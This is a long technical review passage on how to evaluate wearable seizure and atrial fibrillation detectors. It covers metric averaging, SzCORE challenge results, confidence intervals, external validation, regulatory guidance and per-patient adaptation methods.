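The average is the better guide for someone about to buy the device because it describes a patient picked at random, while the pooled figure describes a seizure picked at random, which is probably one of patient A's. For Ali and colleagues' detector, the average was higher than the pooled figure because the detector did worse on patients with many seizures. *RobustSeiz* pools its counts while the SzCORE challenge averages over patients, so their scores are not directly comparable.

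Averaging, however, gives Patient B's sensitivity, based on two seizures, as much weight as A's, based on 20. It also requires a decision about C's precision, which is zero divided by zero. Setting it to zero gives an average precision of 38%, and leaving C out gives 58%.

### How the challenge winner's F1 fell from 43% to 32%

The May 2025 report on the SzCORE challenge lists an F1 of 43% and a precision of 45% for the winning detector, Sz Transformer. The version that Dan and colleagues published in 2026 lists an F1 of 32% and a precision of 29% on the same recordings. Sensitivity is 37% in both.

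The 2026 text describes a rule that accounts for most of this. When a detector raises no alarm for a patient, its precision is undefined, and the organisers set it to zero before averaging. If six of ten patients have a precision of 0.45 and the other four have no detections, the average is 0.45 without those four and 0.27 when they count as zero. The rule doesn't change the average sensitivity, because patients without detections already have a sensitivity of zero. By the same arithmetic, a fall from 45% to 29% means that Sz Transformer raised no alarm for about 23 of the 65 patients.

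Some patients were missing from at least one of the 2025 averages. When all three averages cover the same patients, the average F1 score can't exceed the F1 calculated from average sensitivity and average precision. With an average sensitivity of 37% and precision of 45%, that limit is 41%, but the report gave 43%. The random forest that Dan and colleagues tested in 2024 has the same problem on Siena. Its average sensitivity of 32.9% and precision of 62.5% limit the average F1 to 43%, but the paper gives 59.3%.

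If silent patients are the cause, detectors that raise many alarms should barely have changed, since they flag something in everyone. That is what happened:

| Algorithm | False alarms per day | F1 in 2025 report | F1 in 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer | 1 | 43% | 32% |
| S4Seizure v2 | 2 | 34% | 27% |
| SeizUnet | 4 | 19% | 11% |
| Channel-adaptive | 1 | 14% | 7% |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 14 | 31% | 30% |
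| eventNet | 20 | 14% | 14% |
| zhu-transformer | 24 | 20% | 19% |
| DynaSD | 37 | 6% | 6% |

Sz Transformer's lead over DeepSOZ-HEM shrank from 12 points to 2.

The organisers seem to have calculated F1 from average sensitivity and average precision, although their text describes averaging each patient's F1. If about 36% of patients had gone from missing to zero, the winner's average F1 should have dropped to about 28%, but the 2026 version reports 32%. That is almost exactly the F1 calculated from the new average sensitivity and average precision (37% and 29%), and the same holds for all three versions of S4Seizure. This explanation is inferred from rounded numbers, but it would mean that the winner's true average over patients is lower than 32%.

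Developers can avoid the undefined value by calculating F1 directly from the counts, as 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed), which gives zero for a patient whose seizures were all missed. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that analyse EEG, likewise gives zero to a model that never detects a seizure. Zero would be the wrong score for a detector that raises no alarms for someone who had no seizure while wearing it. Every challenge patient had at least one seizure, but many wearers in a home study would have none, and for them the false alarm rate is the only one of these scores that makes sense.

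### Why the best mean and the best average rank differ

Dan and colleagues also ranked the 28 entries separately for each patient and averaged the ranks. HySEIZa v1 came first with an average rank of 9.30. Sz Transformer, which had the highest F1, came ninth with 12.00.

Two invented detectors show how this can happen. These are their F1 scores on five patients:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Mean F1 | Average rank |
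|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet detector | 90% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 1.6 |
| Noisy detector | 40% | 35% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 27% | 1.4 |

The quiet detector scores much higher than the other detector on two patients and lower, by smaller margins, on three. The mean takes into account how much the scores differ, while the rank depends only on which detector scored higher for each patient. Sz Transformer resembles the quiet detector. HySEIZa v1 found 60% of seizures at 13 false alarms a day, so it rarely scored zero.

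A good average rank doesn't mean a detector is useful, though, because even a tiny F1 in a patient ranks above a zero. Eegwavenet had an F1 of 2% and 237 false alarms a day, yet its average rank (14.72) was better than that of SeizUnet (18.24), which had an F1 of 11% and four false alarms a day.

The organisers compared the detectors patient by patient with a statistical test and found no reliable difference between HySEIZa v1 and seven other entries, including Sz Transformer. Someone choosing between the two leaders, HySEIZa v1 and Sz Transformer, can ignore the small differences in their summary scores and decide whether 13 false alarms a day are tolerable. Neither would help every patient, since all of the top five entries had an F1 of zero for 15 of the 65 patients.

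### How much information a test set contains

As the earlier calculation with test patients and hours showed, more recordings from the same people soon stop adding information. The design effect measures the loss. With m windows per patient and a correlation r between the results on two windows from the same patient, it is

1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the total number of windows by the design effect gives the number of independent windows that would be equally informative. With 20 patients, 1,000 windows each and r = 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so the 20,000 windows are as informative as about 198 independent ones. Longer recordings can't raise that number above 20 / 0.1 = 200.

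Suppose the detector classifies 80% of these windows correctly. Treating all 20,000 as independent gives a margin of error of ±0.6 points, but correcting for a correlation of 0.1 raises it to ±5.6 points. The correlation can be much higher. If a detector either works on a patient's heartbeat or fails on it completely, r is close to 1 and the test set provides little more information than 20 independent observations.

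Pooling makes this worse when a few patients supply most of the events. In the invented example with patients A, B and C, A has 20 of the 24 seizures. If each patient's seizures were all equally easy or hard to detect, the pooled sensitivity would be about as reliable as an average over 1.4 patients.

#### Resampling patients

The bootstrap estimates a margin of error without requiring anyone to know r:

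1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some patients will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the recordings of each patient drawn and recalculate the score.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the scores. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

Resampling windows instead of patients gives a confidence interval that is far too narrow. *RobustSeiz* resampled patients 2,000 times. On the 43 people in the TUH evaluation set, Sz Transformer had an F1 of 0.62 (interval 0.46 to 0.73) and EventNet had 0.71 (0.56 to 0.81). On Siena's 14 patients, EventNet's interval ran from 0.26 to 0.68, which is too wide to tell a mediocre detector from a good one.

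One detector can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Hard patients tend to lower both detectors' scores, so a better comparison repeatedly draws a set of patients, scores both detectors on it, and records the difference. *RobustSeiz* used this paired method to compare each detector's results on clean and altered recordings. The comparison showed that an extra filter lowered Sz Transformer's F1 by 0.07, although the interval around the F1 itself was 0.27 wide.

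The bootstrap resamples only the patients in the test set. If none of them has frontal lobe seizures, resampling cannot show how the detector handles those seizures. The bootstrap also fails when every patient has the same result, because every resample then gives the same score and the interval has no width.

#### When no patient fails

A detector that finds at least one seizure in each of 65 test patients may still fail on some future patients. If it fails on a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no failure in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, roughly 3 / n (the "rule of three"). For 65 patients the exact figure is 4.5%, or about one new patient in 22, and for Siena's 14 patients it is 19%. Showing that the detector fails on fewer than one patient in 100 would take about 300 patients with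 no failures.

Here n is the number of patients, regardless of how many seizures each had. The calculation also assumes that the test patients are a random sample of future users, which patients from one epilepsy unit are not.

### What a report should show

Dan and colleagues ask developers to publish sensitivity, precision, F1 and false alarms per day for each patient where possible, as well as the averages, for both event-based and window-based scoring. A table with one row per patient takes little space and lets readers recalculate the averages under any convention. If the 2025 challenge report had included one, readers could have found the missing patients.

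The summary should give the spread across patients as well as the mean. A mean sensitivity of 50% could come from a detector that finds half of each patient's seizures or from one that finds all of them in half the patients and none in the rest. The range covering the middle half of patients distinguishes these cases, as does the share of patients in whom the detector found nothing. That share should have its own line, split into patients who got no alarms and patients who got only false alarms, because the second group is worse off.

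Developers should also break results down by age, sex and seizure type, since all three can change the signal. R peaks, for example, are smaller on average in women. Sensitivity is easy to calculate for each seizure type, but precision isn't, because a false alarm has no seizure type. An F1 score for focal seizures therefore depends on how false alarms were assigned, which the paper should explain.

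Patient subgroups quickly become small. The challenge's 65 patients included eight children. Even if a detector had worked for all eight, its failure rate among children in general could be as high as 31%. Each group's result should be reported with its number of patients, and a developer who compares many groups should expect one or two to look unusually good or bad by chance.

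## Testing at other hospitals and in daily life

A subject-level split tests a detector on new people, but those people usually went to the same hospital as the training patients, where the same staff attached the same equipment and the same specialists marked the events. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the detector works on another hospital's patients, with a different device, or during daily activities such as cooking.

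The earlier model of a test score can take this into account. Let b_h be how much easier or harder hospital h is than average, with standard deviation σ_b across hospitals:

score = μ + b_h + a_i + e_i

With H hospitals, N patients from each, and recordings long enough to make the noise e_i negligible, the average score estimates μ with variance

σ_b² / H + σ_a² / (H · N)

Suppose that σ_b is 8 points and σ_a is 20 points, as before:

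| Hospitals | Patients from each | Total patients | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 13 | 65 | 4.4 |

Under these assumptions, 65 patients from five hospitals give a better estimate than a thousand from one. The formula also makes internal tests look more accurate than they are, because it assumes the test hospital was chosen at random. A detector tested where it was trained has been fitted to that hospital's equipment and labelling habits, so its b_h is probably positive.

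### From an internal split to home use

Developers can approach real use in steps:

| Test | What is new to the detector | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-level split | Patients | Same hospital, equipment and annotators |
| Later patients at the same hospital | Patients and period | Same hospital and mostly the same equipment |
| Public dataset from elsewhere | Patients, hospital, equipment and annotators | Developers can repeat the test until they like the score |
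| Hidden dataset from elsewhere | The same | Usually hospital equipment instead of the worn device |
| Prospective hospital study with a frozen detector | The worn device and its faults | Patients stay on a ward, and staff attach the sensors |
| Home use | Work, exercise, and sensors that patients attach themselves | Hardly any reliable record of the true events |

A frozen detector has an algorithm and threshold that the developers fix before the first test patient enrols. Home use is the most realistic test, but it has the weakest reference standard because few people can have video and full scalp EEG at home for months. Home studies can measure false alarms and wearability well, but hospital studies give more reliable estimates of sensitivity.

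*Reliable detection of generalized convulsive seizures using an off-the-shelf digital watch* describes a study of 36 adults. The researchers trained an ensemble of decision trees on 68 features from a Samsung watch and tested it by leaving out one patient at a time. They then measured false alarms in patients who had no seizures on the ward, and finally ran the detector on a new group without changing it.

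The epilepsy specialists Beniczky and Ryvlin proposed a similar sequence for seizure detection devices in 2018, with phases numbered 0 to 4. Phases 0 and 1 cover early development and proof of principle, and phase 2 tests a dedicated device on a modest number of patients. Phase 3 requires several centres, real-time detection, a predefined algorithm and threshold, and annotators who don't know when the device raised an alarm. Phase 4 tests the device in patients' homes. The phase describes a study's design, so a device that does badly in a phase 3 study still has phase 3 evidence.

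### What guidelines and regulators ask for

In 2021 the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE) and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN) issued a joint guideline on wearable seizure detection. It found high-quality evidence only for tonic-clonic seizures, according to Macea, Bhagubai and colleagues (2023) in *In-hospital and home-based long-term monitoring of focal epilepsy*. They add that most tests of wearable EEG for focal seizures had taken place in epilepsy units or used electrodes under the scalp.

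In the United States, makers of such devices often use the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 510(k) process, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA record for EpiWatch, a seizure detection app for the Apple Watch, is available on the Innolitics website. It compares the app with existing monitors that don't use EEG and describes it as an adjunct to seizure monitoring for people aged 5 and over, so clearance doesn't mean that the app can replace other monitoring.

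In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The agencies recommend that developers keep training and test data independent, and they list patients, sites and the way the data were acquired as possible sources of dependence. A subject-level split removes only the dependence due to shared patients. Manufacturers are not required to follow these recommendations.

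The American ECG standard EC57 names public databases for testing, including the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. Developers can compare results on these databases, but they can also train on them. *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* (De Guio, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial ECG program whose makers used EC57 records for what they call external validation. It also lists MIT-BIH as part of the large database used to train and validate the program, but doesn't specify which records were used for which purpose, so readers can't tell whether the EC57 records were new to the program.

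### Twenty-eight seizure detectors on 65 Danish patients

The 2025 seizure detection challenge was a hidden external test for most entrants. Dan and colleagues accepted submissions from December 2024 to mid-February 2025. Each team submitted a trained detector in a sealed software package and could use any training data, public or private. The organisers ran the packages themselves, so the teams could not tune their detectors on the test recordings. Nineteen teams submitted 30 entries, of which 28 finished running.

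The recordings came from the Danish Epilepsy Centre in Dianalund and were made between 2018 and 2020 with 19 scalp electrodes. Patients were 5 to 66 years old, with a median age of 34, and each contributed 18 to 98 hours of recordings. Three specialists marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The portable recorders let patients move around, which probably made these recordings noisier than many public ones.

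| Algorithm | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer | 37% | 1 | 29% | 32% |
| Van Gogh Detect | 39% | 3 | 25% | 30% |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 14 | 21% | 30% |
| S4Seizure v2 | 30% | 2 | 25% | 27% |
| S4Seizure v1 | 49% | 7 | 19% | 27% |
| HySEIZa v2 | 72% | 29 | 8% | 14% |
| Random Forest | 5% | 1 | 4% | 5% |
| SeizFormer | 77% | 83 | 2% | 4% |

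The first five rows are the top five entries, and the other rows show how widely the remaining entries varied. Fifteen of the 28 entries had an F1 of 6% or less. No entry found more than half of the seizures with fewer than ten false alarms a day.

Nearly every team had reported a much higher F1 on data it chose itself. Dan and colleagues call the difference a generalization gap, but it doesn't measure only the cross-patient gap, because the teams had used different datasets and scoring methods. F1 also falls when seizures are rarer, even if the detector works equally well. JoVE's *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE*, a machine-written summary, describes a study in which researchers found 19 papers on detectors for new patients, rebuilt three of the detectors and scored all three with SzCORE to remove the difference in scoring. The results still differed significantly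 from the published ones. The detectors found over 90% of seizures, but only 10 to 40% of their alarms were correct.

The top five entries all scored zero on 15 of the 65 patients (23%), but with a sample this small, the true share of such patients could be anywhere from about 15 to 35%. Two of the five entries use the same S4Seizure design with different thresholds, so four designs failed on these patients. Poor scalp signals can't be the whole explanation, because the organisers included only patients with at least one seizure that specialists could see in the EEG. Dan and colleagues suggest that these patients have seizure patterns that none of the detectors had learned. That would be an appearance shift, which a new threshold can't fix.

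The detectors mostly missed the same seizures but raised different false alarms. Short seizures were the hardest to detect, and one seizure was missed by all 28 detectors. Time of day made little difference, with 22.5% of the hard seizures and 27.8% of the easy ones happening at night. For 91% of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the detectors made the same mistake. Most false alarms therefore seem to come from quirks of individual detectors rather than from something like a cough or a loose wire, which would affect them all. Requiring several detectors to agree should remove many false alarms, but it would also miss the seizures that only a few detectors find.

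The abstract's claim that the best entry surpassed earlier methods seems too generous. The entry did beat the winner of a 2020 challenge, which found 12% of seizures at a similar false alarm rate, although on different data and with different scoring rules. But the paper also cites an F1 of 44.1% for Encevis 1.7, a commercial program, on comparable recordings with slightly more permissive scoring. Commercial programs in that comparison found 68 to 81% of seizures, but with more false alarms.

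All the patients came from one centre, in Dianalund, so the challenge doesn't measure how well the detectors would work at an average hospital. The organisers still accept new entries, so teams that submit repeatedly could gradually fit their detectors to these 65 patients, even without access to the recordings.

### How well atrial fibrillation detection transfers

AF detection transfers well between hospitals when the ECG is readable and the rhythm is irregular, but poorly for atrial flutter with a regular pulse. Precision still drops where AF is rare.

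ArNet2, the network that uses only RR intervals, is an early example from 2023. Its developers trained it on Holter recordings from 2,147 patients in Virginia, then tested it on 402 patients in the United States, Israel, Japan and China. F1 was 0.95 in both China and the United States and lowest in Israel, at 0.90. It missed 70% of flutter windows, so it did worse in groups where flutter was common. F1 was 0.94 for women and 0.90 for men, who accounted for 83% of the flutter windows.

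The developers also ran ArNet2 on 1,825 consecutive Holter recordings from a hospital in Haifa. Consecutive recordings are a fairer test than recordings picked for containing AF. The network flagged a recording if it estimated that AF or flutter filled more than 4% of it. It found 169 of the 188 recordings with AF or flutter and wrongly flagged 59 of the other 1,637. Fifty of those 59 showed another heart problem, so a doctor's time on them would still have been useful. The recordings it missed typically had only about a minute of AF or flutter.

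Gupta, Panwar and Roy (2026), in *HeartBeatAI*, show that moving to a new dataset affects the detection of AF differently from that of other diagnoses. They used 42,555 short 12-lead hospital ECGs from four datasets and sorted them into seven classes, including AF, normal rhythm and several kinds of early beats and blocked conduction. They trained their network on three datasets, tested it on the fourth, and compared the results with those from training and testing within one dataset. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the classes.

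| Test dataset | Macro F1, trained on the same dataset | Macro F1, trained on the other three | F1 for AF alone, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Georgia | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| PTB-XL | 0.75 | 0.42 | – |

Accuracy fell from 91% to 62% on PTB-XL and from 80% to 59% on CPSC2018. Because 79% of the recordings in PTB-XL are normal, a program that called every recording normal would have been more accurate than the network. AF detection declined much less. On the Georgia dataset, the F1 for AF was 0.84 when the network was trained on that dataset and 0.76 when it was not. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smaller decline to the irregular RR intervals in AF. Scores on Chapman were high partly because that dataset contains only normal rhythm and AF, which makes the task easier.

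The paper's text gives a 26% fall in accuracy in Georgia, but its results table shows a fall from 0.95 to 0.78, or about 18%. The contrast between AF and the rest holds with either figure.

#### Handheld recorders and screening

De Guio and colleagues tested the Willem platform, made by the Spanish company Idoven, on the 8,528 public handheld recordings from the CinC2017 challenge, none of which had been used to train it. The program's sensitivity was 84.2%, its specificity 97.6% and its precision 78.0%. A rules-based program that uses only the intervals between beats found 48.7% of the AF recordings, so irregular intervals are a weaker sign of AF when the recording is short and other rhythm disorders are common.

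These scores use labels that cardiologists revised, and the cardiologists checked mainly the recordings where the program disagreed with the original label. Such a review can only raise the program's scores, because it removes apparent errors and leaves alone any recording that the label and the program both got wrong. The effect was small here, since precision with the original labels was 75.2%. Several authors work for Idoven.

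The paper is wrong to compare its 78% precision favourably with the 52% that the handheld device's own software reached in a large primary-care trial, because AF was much rarer in the trial. Cardiologists confirmed AF in 412 of the trial's 31,376 recordings, or 1.3%, compared with 8.9% of the CinC2017 recordings. With 84.2% sensitivity and 97.6% specificity, Willem's precision at 1.3% would be about 32%. That estimate may be too low, because 28% of the CinC2017 recordings show some other abnormal rhythm, and specificity would probably be higher in ordinary primary care.

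#### Recordings of a day or more

Sedha (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, tested a network on 1,039 recordings of 24 to 48 hours from Kuopio University Hospital in Finland. The training data came from 15,242 patients, including 4,346 from the same hospital in earlier years. Although the training data covered several countries and recorders, the test was not external because it used later patients from a hospital already in the training data.

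The network found AF or flutter in all 142 recordings that contained it, and wrongly reported it in 11 of the other 897. It detected 96.4% of the hours in AF or flutter. In nine recordings it detected less than 90% of those hours, and all nine showed flutter in which the ventricles followed every second, third or fourth atrial beat. Flutter of this kind produces a steady pulse, which interval-based detectors miss. The network also missed some of it, even with three full ECG channels.

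Sedha excluded patients with pacemakers, a common source of false alarms, so the specificity of 98.77% is probably somewhat higher than it would be across all patients. Even at that specificity, precision would fall from 93% to about 45% if only 1% of recordings contained AF. Several authors own shares in a company that makes ECG software. The earlier chest-strap study found the same difference between AF and flutter.

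### Wristbands and convulsions

Wristbands now detect nearly all tonic-clonic seizures in hospital. *High Accuracy for Detecting Tonic Clonic Seizures (TCSs) Using an Apple Watch* (Krauss, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested the EpiWatch app on 242 people aged 5 and over in four children's and two adult epilepsy units. A central panel classified the seizures from video-EEG without knowing what the app had detected. The app found 46 of 47 tonic-clonic seizures in 16,189 hours. The one it missed was in an adolescent while a caregiver was holding down the arm with the watch.

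There were 56 false alarms, or 0.08 a day. Twenty were other seizures with movement, which a caregiver might still want to know about. HealthDay (2026) reports a median delay of 31.5 seconds and no missed convulsions during sleep. EpiWatch Inc. funded the study, and several authors have ties to the company.

The sensitivity estimate is based on only 37 of the 242 participants, those who had a tonic-clonic seizure, according to the American Academy of Neurology's press release *Study: Smartwatch app detects seizures with low rate of false alarms* (2026). The app missed a seizure in one of them. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, it could miss a seizure in up to 12% of future patients.

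The press release also puts the false alarm rate 90% below that of other devices, which it lists at 0.67 to 2.52 a day. A rival wristband, the Embrace2, has since matched the lower rate of 0.08 a day. Jahani and colleagues at the Université de Montréal tested the Embrace2, which measures movement and skin conductance, on 72 patients in a Canadian epilepsy unit. *Mixed Results for Wearable Device's Seizure Detection*, a news summary of their study, reports 29 false alarms in 373 days. The wristband detected all 16 convulsive seizures that occurred while it was working, with a median delay of 25 seconds.

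The detector caught none of the 510 focal seizures without convulsions, so it found 3% of all the seizures these patients had. Its makers never intended it to detect seizures without convulsions, but a patient or doctor who reads "100% sensitivity" could easily assume that a month with few or no recorded seizures was a good one.

An alarm also has to reach someone. One of the 16 alerts failed because the Wi-Fi had dropped out. Seven of the successful ones came at night, when no EEG technicians were on duty, and nurses responded to three of those.

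False alarm rates for related devices vary widely between studies. *Evaluation of commercially available seizure detection wearables in Canada* lists an earlier phase 2 study supporting the Embrace2, in which 53 of 54 seizures in 31 patients were detected, but with 1.25 false alarms a day. *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio, 2026) pooled 31 studies of tonic-clonic seizures, all with video-EEG as the reference, and found an average sensitivity of 89.9% and an average of 1.43 false alarms a day. Rates in individual studies ranged from 0.02 to 53 a day, so the average does not describe any particular device.

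#### Convulsions at home

Chen, Bistoni and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance of an FDA-Cleared Seizure Detector*, followed 35 people who wore the EpiMonitor, a newer wristband from the maker of the Embrace2, for 2,491 days of daily life. The EpiMonitor detected 103 of 107 tonic-clonic seizures. The last column in this table is calculated from the counts and rates in the three studies.

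| Device and setting | Tonic-clonic seizures found | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiWatch, six hospital units | 46 of 47 | 0.08 | 45% |
| Embrace2, one hospital unit | 16 of 16 | 0.08 | 36% |
| EpiMonitor, daily life | 103 of 107 | 0.24 | 15% |

The Embrace2 and EpiMonitor patients had convulsions equally often, about one every 23 days. The lower precision at home therefore comes from a false alarm rate three times as high. Only 8.3% of the false alarms came at night. False alarm rates differed a lot between people, and about three in ten had more than one every five days.

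The sensitivity at home is probably slightly overestimated. Two reviewers checked the wristband's signals, but only for events that the device or a person had reported. If the wristband missed a convulsion while the patient slept alone, the convulsion could go unrecorded and not be counted as a miss. Empatica, which makes the wristband, funded and ran the study.

### Behind-the-ear EEG and focal seizures

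The public SeizeIT2 recordings belong to a larger project that also tested the complete system. *A multicenter, video-EEG-based validation of a multimodal wearable device* reports this test in 192 adults, who wore the Sensor Dot for five days on average and had 616 focal seizures. The detector combined behind-the-ear EEG with ECG. Its developers had trained it on SeizeIT1, so its training data included no recordings from the Sensor Dot or from hospitals other than Leuven.

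The detector found 447 seizures, a sensitivity of 73%, but only 0.4% of its alarms were correct. It raised about six false alarms an hour, or 150 a day. That is too many for daily use, so the researchers used the detector as a filter. One specialist, who did not know when the seizures had happened, reviewed the data from all the sensors for every flagged stretch and kept the stretches that looked like seizures.

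Human review raised precision to 83% and cut sensitivity to 31%. The specialist kept 193 seizures and rejected 254 that the algorithm had found. Review took about eight minutes for each day of recording, which works out at roughly three seconds per flagged stretch. That speed may explain some of the lost seizures, but the signal itself explains more:

| Worn EEG during the seizure | Seizures | Found after review |
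|---|---|---|
| Clear seizure pattern | 245 | 71% |
| No apparent pattern | 182 | 2% |
| Hidden by artifacts | 189 | 7% |

In 60% of the seizures, the worn electrodes recorded nothing that a specialist could recognise. The researchers knew the true seizure times when they judged this, so even the "clear" patterns may be harder to spot without that information. The combined system found 82% of seizures that became tonic-clonic, 37% of those with impaired awareness and 14% of those in which the patient stayed aware. It found 47% of seizures from the temporal lobe, which is close to the electrodes, and 6% of those from the frontal lobe.

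In a subset of the same patients, seizure diaries captured 47% of seizures, well above the system's 31%, although the paper calls the two sensitivities comparable. The system was more precise, since only 60% of diary entries matched a real seizure.

#### The same sensor at home

Macea and colleagues also trained a detector on SeizeIT1 and tested it in hospital and at home, using only the Sensor Dot's EEG. It found 52% of 21 focal seizures in hospital and 23% of 101 seizures that outpatients reported over periods of up to eight months. It raised 7.1 false alarms an hour in hospital and 7.8 at home.

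The two sensitivities were measured against different references, full scalp EEG in hospital and the patient's own diary at home. If only 60% of the diary entries were real seizures, as in SeizeIT2, then about 61 of the 101 were real and the detector found 38% of them. The drop would then be from 52% to 38%, and with 21 hospital seizures in ten patients, chance could account for much of that. Patients also fail to report some seizures. The hospital patients reported only 15 of their 21, and during sleep at home, when the signal was cleaner, the detector found 19 unreported seizures that aren't counted in the 23%.

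Other choices made the home figure look better. A neurologist removed recordings with badly placed patches before the test, which a live device can't do. The outpatients had all already had seizures recorded in hospital, and only 16 of the 80 people the researchers considered took part.

Patients also have to keep wearing the sensor. Macea and colleagues estimated a 62% chance that a participant would still be using it after six months, and side effects were the main reason for stopping. *Improving epilepsy monitoring using long-term, in-home-bi-modal seizure monitoring device* describes a pilot study of another behind-the-ear system. Most patients wore the device comfortably, but the caregivers of three bedridden patients had little time left to attach electrodes and log seizures, and one of the three gave up.

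## Adapting a detector to one patient

Once someone starts wearing a detector, it records that person's own signal, which no training set contained and which developers can use to adapt the detector. The changes range from adjusting a single number, which needs a few days of unlabelled recording, to retraining a network several times a day with a specialist's help.

Researchers built personal detectors long before foundation models existed. Ali Shoeb and John Guttag of MIT trained a separate seizure detector for each patient in what is now the CHB-MIT dataset. Each was a support vector machine that used the strength of several frequency bands in every scalp channel. In 2010 they reported that, after training on two or more seizures per patient, the detectors found 96% of 173 test seizures with a median of two false alarms a day. The general detector that Ali and colleagues trained on the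 other children in the same dataset found 59% of seizures and raised 4.79 false alarms an hour. This comparison somewhat favors the personal detectors, because Shoeb and Guttag left out one recording at a time, so a detector could train on recordings made after the test recording.

Heartbeat classifiers have a similar history. *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway* (Kim, 2026) describes early designs that added a small classifier trained on the first labelled beats of a recording, and later ones that trained a whole neural network on the first few minutes. Five minutes contain about 350 beats at a resting heart rate, which a cardiologist can label in one sitting. Five minutes of EEG from someone with epilepsy usually contain no seizure, which causes much of the difficulty of personalising seizure detectors.

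### Moving the threshold

The invented patient whose background scores sit one standard deviation higher than usual gets 28 false alarms a day from a threshold meant to give one. Nearly every alarm is false, so the developer can count them without any labels and raise the threshold until about one a day remains. One day of recording is enough to distinguish a rate of 28 a day from one a day, but setting the rate precisely takes longer. At a true rate of one a day, a week's count can easily range from 2 to 13.

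Raising the threshold for a patient with higher background scores can reduce sensitivity. Suppose seizure scores are normally distributed with a mean one standard deviation above the old threshold, so the detector flags 84% of seizure windows. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation leaves that figure unchanged if this patient's seizure scores are higher by the same amount. If only the background scores are higher, the figure falls to 50%. Unlabelled recordings contain too few seizures to show which case applies.

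### Using the patient's own normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each feature and divide by a standard deviation, both calculated from the training data. Adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN) recalculates them from the new patient's unlabelled signal, on the theory that this cancels differences in electrodes and anatomy.

AdaBN works badly on ECG. Kim tested it on heartbeat classification in 493 people who wore a chest patch, adapting on the first five minutes of each recording and scoring the rest. The average F1 for two kinds of abnormal beat was 34.5% without adaptation and 24.7% with AdaBN. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for ECG Classification*, trained a network on German hospital ECGs and adapted it to Chinese and American ones. Adaptation lowered macro F1 over six diagnoses, including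 AF, from 60.6% to 49.5%.

The likely cause is that the classes occur in different proportions in a patient's signal than in the training data. Suppose a feature averages 1 for normal beats and 5 for ventricular ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. In a training set with equal numbers of both, the average is 3, and the network learns to label anything above it ventricular. In a patient whose beats are 99% normal, the average is 1.04. AdaBN moves the dividing line to 1.04, so the network labels 47% of the normal beats ventricular. Kim found this pattern in the patch recordings, where 98.6% of the beats in the first five minutes were normal. AdaBN raised sensitivity for ventricular beats to 92%, but only 14% of the beats it flagged as ventricular actually were.

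That can't be the whole explanation, because AdaBN still scored below the unadapted network on all four test sets when Kim artificially rebalanced the classes. The problem could be at least as bad for seizure detectors, since developers often train them on balanced windows and the wearer's first hours are nearly all background.

Jiang and colleagues did better with a more cautious method. Their network learns from its own predictions, but only on recordings that are clean enough and where its predictions are confident. Adapting to a whole dataset raised macro F1 from 60.6% to 62.4%. Starting afresh for every ten-second recording, which is closer to adapting to one person, raised it to 62.6%.

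Methods without labels can do little about an appearance shift. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines*, the study of behind-the-ear EEG, notes that earlier unlabelled methods for seizures bring the overall distributions of two patients' signals closer together but can't correct a difference in what a seizure looks like. Some methods compare the new patient's signal with each training patient's and give more weight to the similar ones. Li and colleagues explain that this weighting is meant to avoid negative transfer, in which data from very different people make the detector worse.

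### Comparing windows with class averages

Prototype classification needs a few labelled examples and no further training. The pretrained network turns each labelled window x into a list of features f(x). The prototype of class k is the average over the patient's set S_k of examples from that class:

c_k = (1 / |S_k|) × sum of f(x) over the windows x in S_k

The classifier then compares a new window with each prototype, using the squared distance d:

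p(k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), c_k)) / sum over all classes j of exp(−d(f(x), c_j))

Suppose the network produces only two features. A patient has two labelled seizure windows at (4, 1) and (2, 3), so the seizure prototype is (3, 2). Three background windows at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2) give a background prototype of (0, 1). A new window at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 2 from the seizure prototype and 4 from the background one, so its probability of being a seizure is e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 88%.

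The formula treats both classes as equally common, so the detector still needs a threshold suited to rare events. It also assumes that one average can represent all of a patient's seizures. If a patient has two seizure patterns, the prototype falls somewhere between them and may not resemble either.

Kim's method adapts prototypes without labels. It starts with one prototype per kind of beat, learned from other people. In the first five minutes, it picks out beats that are almost certainly normal, calculates how their shape differs from the normal prototype, and moves that prototype accordingly. It moves the supraventricular prototype in the same way, because those beats usually reach the ventricles along the normal path and share the patient's peculiarities. It leaves the ventricular prototype where it was, because ventricular beats take a different path.

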